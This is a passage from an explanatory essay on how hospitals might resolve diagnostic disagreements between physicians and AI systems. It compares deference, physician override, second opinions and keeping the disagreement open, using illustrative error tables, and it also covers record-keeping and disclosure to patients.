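Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician-in-charge, the conflict "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the system confirms her diagnosis, she needs to do nothing more.

They support the rule with the earlier analogy of the colleague who dies before explaining a conflicting diagnosis. The first physician may not simply adopt that diagnosis, so presumably she would consult a living colleague. Under the rule, she would do the same when a system's diagnosis conflicts with hers.

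The rule works best when the second physician agrees with the system. Dr. Parker's colleague might argue that the old bleed was minor and that the clot is the greater danger. His reasons would not explain how PE-TER reached its recommendation, but Dr. Parker could discuss them with him, and a human would now support the recommendation. If he agrees with her instead, neither of them can explain why PE-TER's recommendation differs from theirs. Her decision is still easier to defend, especially if he assessed the patient before hearing her opinion.

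One detail missing from the rule is whose view prevails if the physicians differ. Kempt and Nagel's blog post about the rule, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, describes the extra physician as breaking the tie, which suggests a majority vote. But they also want the physician-in-charge to settle the final diagnosis, which she can hardly do if two votes can overrule her. It would be more consistent to require her to consult the colleague but leave the decision to her.

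It is also unclear what counts as a contradiction between the physician and the system. Kempt and Nagel write in one place that the system must deviate "too far" from the physician's opinion, but they don't say how far that is. If a physician puts the probability of cancer at 14 percent and the system puts it at 18 percent, they differ, but at a biopsy threshold of 20 percent neither would recommend a biopsy. It seems sensible to call a colleague only if the difference would change what happens to the patient.

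Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, and treatment for an embolism works only if it comes promptly. This objection is serious when a patient is deteriorating, but less so for Dr. Parker's patient, who is stable and whom she was going to monitor anyway. A call to a colleague in the same hospital might take ten minutes. At night in a small hospital there may be nobody to call, so a hospital that adopts the rule also has to decide what treatment patients receive while they wait for a second opinion.

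They also object that the second physician may propose yet another treatment, which adds to the uncertainty. Their example is drugs that dissolve clots, an odd choice for a small clot in a stable patient, but the second physician could easily suggest a short course of blood thinners, leaving three opinions and no majority. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows an embolism, a third opinion has to match one of the first two. Kempt and Nagel designed the rule for diagnosis, so the objection counts mainly against extending it to treatment.

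### How much work the rule creates, and what it misses

Suppose a physician and a system each answer the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases, and each is right 90 percent of the time. The number of cases that need a second physician depends on how often the first physician and the system are wrong about the same patients.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Errors independent | Both wrong in 5% of cases |
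|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only the physician right | 90 | 50 |
| Only the system right | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Cases that need a second physician | 180 | 100 |
| Chance that an agreed diagnosis is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

If the errors are independent, 180 cases need a second physician and 10 shared errors pass unnoticed. If both are wrong in 5 percent of cases, only 100 cases need one, but 50 errors pass. A hospital manager who saw the number of conflicts fall from 180 to 100 might think that things were improving. For any given accuracy, however, fewer disagreements mean more shared errors:

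cases where both are wrong = (physician's errors + system's errors − disagreements) / 2

The last row of the table shows how agreement can mislead a physician. Before she sees the system's answer, she has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the system agrees, she is right to feel more confident. But if she assumes that its errors are independent of hers, she will put her chance of being wrong at about 1 percent when it may be nearly 6. Agreement on a wrong diagnosis is the false confirmation described earlier, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that it can also discourage the clinician from questioning the output.

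The rule of disagreement does not address false confirmation, since it requires no further check when the system agrees with the physician. Jongsma and Sand think that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, so they conclude that the rule would have to require another physician in every case. This would eliminate the expected efficiency gains, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

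Checking every agreed case would take a lot of physicians' time. If errors are independent, physicians would review 820 agreed cases to look for 10 errors. A hospital could instead check a random sample. By checking one agreed case in ten, it should find about one shared error if the errors are independent and about five if they overlap as in the table. Over a few thousand cases, that difference would be enough to tell whether the errors are independent or overlap, but sampling would not help most of the patients with wrong diagnoses.

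The value of the consultations depends on how accurate the second physician is on the disputed cases. If she is right about 90 percent of the 180, she gets 18 wrong, and the 10 shared errors bring the total to 28, compared with 100 for the first physician alone. But disputed cases are often the hard ones. If she does no better than a coin toss, she gets 90 wrong, the total is again 100, and the hospital has paid for 180 consultations without reducing errors.

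Whether the rule saves work also depends on what the hospital did before. German breast cancer screening already uses double reading, so 1,000 women require at least 2,000 readings. If the system replaced one expert, and a second expert read only the cases where the first disagreed with the system, there would be 1,180. In a clinic where one physician decides alone, the same rule would add 180 readings. Kempt and Nagel admit that the rule gives up some of the efficiency expected from AI, because the physician still has to make her own diagnosis first.

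A system may be a worse second reader than its accuracy suggests. In a 2024 statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies noted that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and AI will catch each other's errors, partly because of automation bias. If the radiologist has seen the system's answer, the two readings are no longer independent.

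The rule might even make this worse, because a busy physician can avoid a consultation by adopting the system's answer. If physicians quietly did this in half of the 180 conflicts, chosen at random, consultations would fall to 90. The physicians would correct 45 of their own errors but adopt 45 of the system's, so the errors hidden by apparent agreement would rise from 10 to 55.

In their blog post, Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will look at the system's diagnosis first and then work backwards to justify a matching one. Their remedies are professional ethics and a "merely reactive" system, which presumably responds only after the physician has made her own diagnosis. A hospital could go further and require a consultation whenever that first diagnosis conflicts with the system's, even if she then changes her mind.

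### Keeping the disagreement open

Pozzi and colleagues think the other three policies wrongly assume that either the physician or the system must prevail. A disagreement can be a sign of reasonable uncertainty, and physicians who recognise this may act more cautiously. They can repeat a test, postpone or change a treatment, adjust a dose, or refer the patient to a different specialist. Dr. Parker, for example, might prescribe a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues don't think this would overrule PE-TER, because she would have prescribed nothing without its recommendation.

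The best argument for this policy is that it treats the system's output as information. Dr. Parker might order an ultrasound of the patient's legs, where such clots usually begin. If the scan showed another clot, she would have a new reason to treat the patient, based on evidence that neither her first assessment nor PE-TER's output included.

The weakness of keeping the disagreement open is that the patient has to receive some care in the meantime, and any care favors one side. If Dr. Parker monitors the patient while thinking it over, she is following her own original recommendation. Unless she sets a time limit and decides which findings would change her mind, she could be overruling the system without admitting it.

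A compromise can also be worse than either original plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 patients like this one, a full dose leaves 1 with a dangerous embolism and 6 with a serious bleed, while monitoring leaves 6 with an embolism and 1 with a bleed. If the two harms are equally bad, neither plan is better, because each harms 7 patients. A short course that led to 4 embolisms and 4 bleeds would harm 8 and be the worst choice, but one that led to 2 embolisms and 3 bleeds would harm 5 and be the best. Dr. Parker should choose the short course only if the evidence supports it, not because it lies halfway between two opinions.

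Physicians may also gather evidence mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A test is worth ordering if at least one of its possible results would change the treatment; otherwise it helps only the physician.

### Choosing the workflow by performance

A hospital could also choose between these policies for each task by looking at performance figures. A 2026 proposal, *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?*, bases the workflow on the relative accuracy of the physician and the system and on how often each is right when the other is wrong. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) uses the similar idea of "diagnostic complementarity" to explain when radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone.

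A hospital needs to know how often the system and the physician each make errors, and how often a second physician is right about the disputed cases. For example, in 1,000 cases, a system might make 50 errors and a physician 150, while a second physician would be right about 90 percent of the disputed cases.

| | Errors mostly shared | Errors mostly different |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 45 | 10 |
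| Only the system wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Only the physician wrong | 105 | 140 |
| Disagreements | 110 | 180 |
| System right in disagreements | 95% | 78% |
| Errors if the physician always defers | 50 | 50 |
| Errors if a second physician decides the conflicts | 56 | 28 |

Neither the physician's accuracy nor the system's differs between the two columns. When the physician and the system make mostly the same errors, the system is nearly always right when they disagree, and a second physician who is right 90 percent of the time slightly increases the number of errors. When they make mostly different errors, the same second physician cuts the number of errors almost in half. A second physician who decides the conflicts helps only if she is right about them more often than the side the hospital would otherwise follow.

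If the physician is more accurate than the system, the same reasoning favours letting her overrule it unless it points to something she can check. This approach works best for diagnoses that somebody can later confirm. It does not help much with Dr. Parker's case, because nobody finds out how the patient would have done on the other treatment.

The figures also depend on physicians behaving as planned, which the prostate study gives reason to doubt. Measuring the errors of the whole workflow is safer than calculating them from separate accuracies. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) did this by counting how often a system's advice corrected physicians and how often it misled them. The advice misled some physicians, but every specialist gained on balance. The researchers conclude that collaboration helps particularly with rare diseases,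 where physicians working alone are least accurate.

Some designers would rather prevent conflicts. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a program called CoDoC, which either relies on an AI model's reading of an image or hands the case to a clinician, depending on the model's confidence. Another program, by Strong and colleagues, passes uncertain cases to a human with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports a similar proposal by Rajpurkar and Topol, who would let AI handle some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and both work together on the rest. Rajpurkar says radiologists are currently "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

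Dividing the cases between physicians and the AI saves a lot of work. But if only the AI reads an image, no physician can disagree with it, and its errors stay hidden until the patient falls ill. A hospital that divides cases this way still needs physicians to read a random sample of the AI's cases without knowing its answers.

### Recording reasons

A hospital needs records to choose a workflow by performance. The records that NHS Resolution advises hospitals to keep are mainly for preparing for legal claims. To learn from disagreements, a hospital also needs to record the physician's diagnosis before she sees the system's output, because otherwise an agreement may only mean that she changed her mind. It also needs to record patients' eventual outcomes, including in cases where everyone agreed.

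The entry can be short, though a reviewer would learn almost nothing from "clinical judgment" alone. Dr. Parker could write that PE-TER recommended a full dose, that she preferred monitoring because of the earlier bleed and the patient's stable condition, and that she would start treatment if an ultrasound showed another clot. A reviewer could then see that she had considered the recommendation and what would have changed her mind.

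Jongsma and Sand suggest teaching physicians to watch for a decline in a system's accuracy and for poor-quality data. Records of disagreements can help, since a sudden rise after a software update suggests that something has changed. A fall also deserves attention, because physicians may have stopped checking the system's output.

Physicians may be reluctant to record disagreements that a lawyer could later use against them. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that the AMA called in November 2026 for federal and state laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Such a shield would protect a physician who followed a faulty recommendation, but whether it would protect one who rejected a correct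 recommendation is less clear. If it didn't, physicians would have another reason to agree with the system.

### Telling the patient

Pozzi and colleagues think that Dr. Parker's disagreement with PE-TER gives her a duty of transparency. She has to tell the patient about the embolism, which nobody disputes, and possibly also that she based her judgment partly on an AI system. They do not say whether she must mention that the system recommended something else.

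The ethicist Rosalind McDougall's work on patients' values gives physicians a reason to tell the patient about the disagreement. In a 2019 discussion of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, she argued that if such a system contains fixed and hidden value judgments, medicine could slide back towards paternalism, with the computer taking the doctor's old role of deciding what is best for the patient. For instance, a ranking by expected survival suits a patient who wants to live as long as possible but not one who cares more about avoiding side effects. McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals and help physicians and patients decide together.

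Her argument applies to physicians as well. Dr. Parker's preference for monitoring also reflects how bad she thinks a bleed is compared with an embolism, and the patient may not share that view. If she presents only her own plan, the patient might never learn that another defensible plan exists. The patient's fear of bleeding favours monitoring, but it comes from past experience and may be out of proportion to the present risk. Dr. Parker should therefore explain how likely each harm is under each plan, as far as anyone knows, before she asks which harm matters more to the patient. AHRQ, the American federal agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly recommends treating the patient, the clinician and the AI as a diagnostic team whose goals reflect the priorities of the patient and family.

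Values cannot settle whether there is a clot, however. They bear on a diagnosis only through the threshold for acting on it.

A physician who mentions a disagreement to a patient may lose some of the patient's trust. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, had participants talk to a language model playing a doctor in a stress-management session. They thought the doctor was lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. The result suggests a similar risk for physicians, although a simulated therapist is very different from an emergency physician.

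Patients may also side with the system for poor reasons. Digital Health Insights describes an MIT study in which people read answers to medical questions from physicians and from an AI. They found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when they were wrong. They did not know which answers came from the AI, so they were responding to the writing and not to AI's reputation. A physician who hands over the system's polished printout and adds a hurried comment of her own should expect the patient to favor the printout.

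It seems reasonable for a physician to disclose a disagreement if it could change what the patient chooses, as Dr. Parker's clearly could. If the physician has traced a false alarm to a scratched image, the patient has nothing to decide and doesn't need to hear about it. It is harder to decide what to do about screening flags that the radiologist has rejected. In the earlier example, 810 of 10,000 women had a rejected flag, and about 18 of those 810 had cancer. Telling all 810 would frighten nearly 800 healthy women, but telling none would deny the women with cancer a chance to ask for another test. The clinic could explain before the mammogram how it deals with flags and let each woman choose whether to hear about a rejected one.

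### Whether one protocol can fit all cases

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for every kind of disagreement would be undesirable. Disagreements have too many sources, and either side, both or neither may be right. The examples above support this conclusion, because each of the four policies works best in some cases and poorly in others.

| Policy | When it seems best |
|---|---|
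| Defer to the system | It has a clearly better record in similar conflicts, and the physician knows nothing relevant that it lacks |
| Let the physician overrule it | She has the better record, or she knows something that would change the recommendation |
| Call in a second physician | Neither side is clearly better, their errors differ, and there is time |
| Keep the disagreement open | Waiting is safe, and more evidence could change the decision |

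Leaving everything to the physician's discretion is risky. When she is tired and worried about being sued, she will probably do whatever is easiest to defend, which for now is often agreeing with the system. A hospital can have a protocol without prescribing the same answer every time. The protocol could require her to record her own diagnosis first, check for errors, and ask how urgent the decision is and whether physicians or the system have usually been right in such conflicts. She would then choose a policy for handling the disagreement.

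The patient is stable, neither Dr. Parker nor the system has the better record, and the remaining dispute is largely about which harm is worse. Following these steps, she could order the ultrasound, consult a colleague if one is free, and then let the patient choose between the treatments that still seem defensible.

Even a flexible protocol assumes that a physician is present to disagree with the system. Kempt and Nagel make an exception to their rule for places without doctors, if someone develops a system that laypeople can use safely. They think the duty to provide care there would outweigh the concern about misdiagnosis, since patients would otherwise get no diagnosis.
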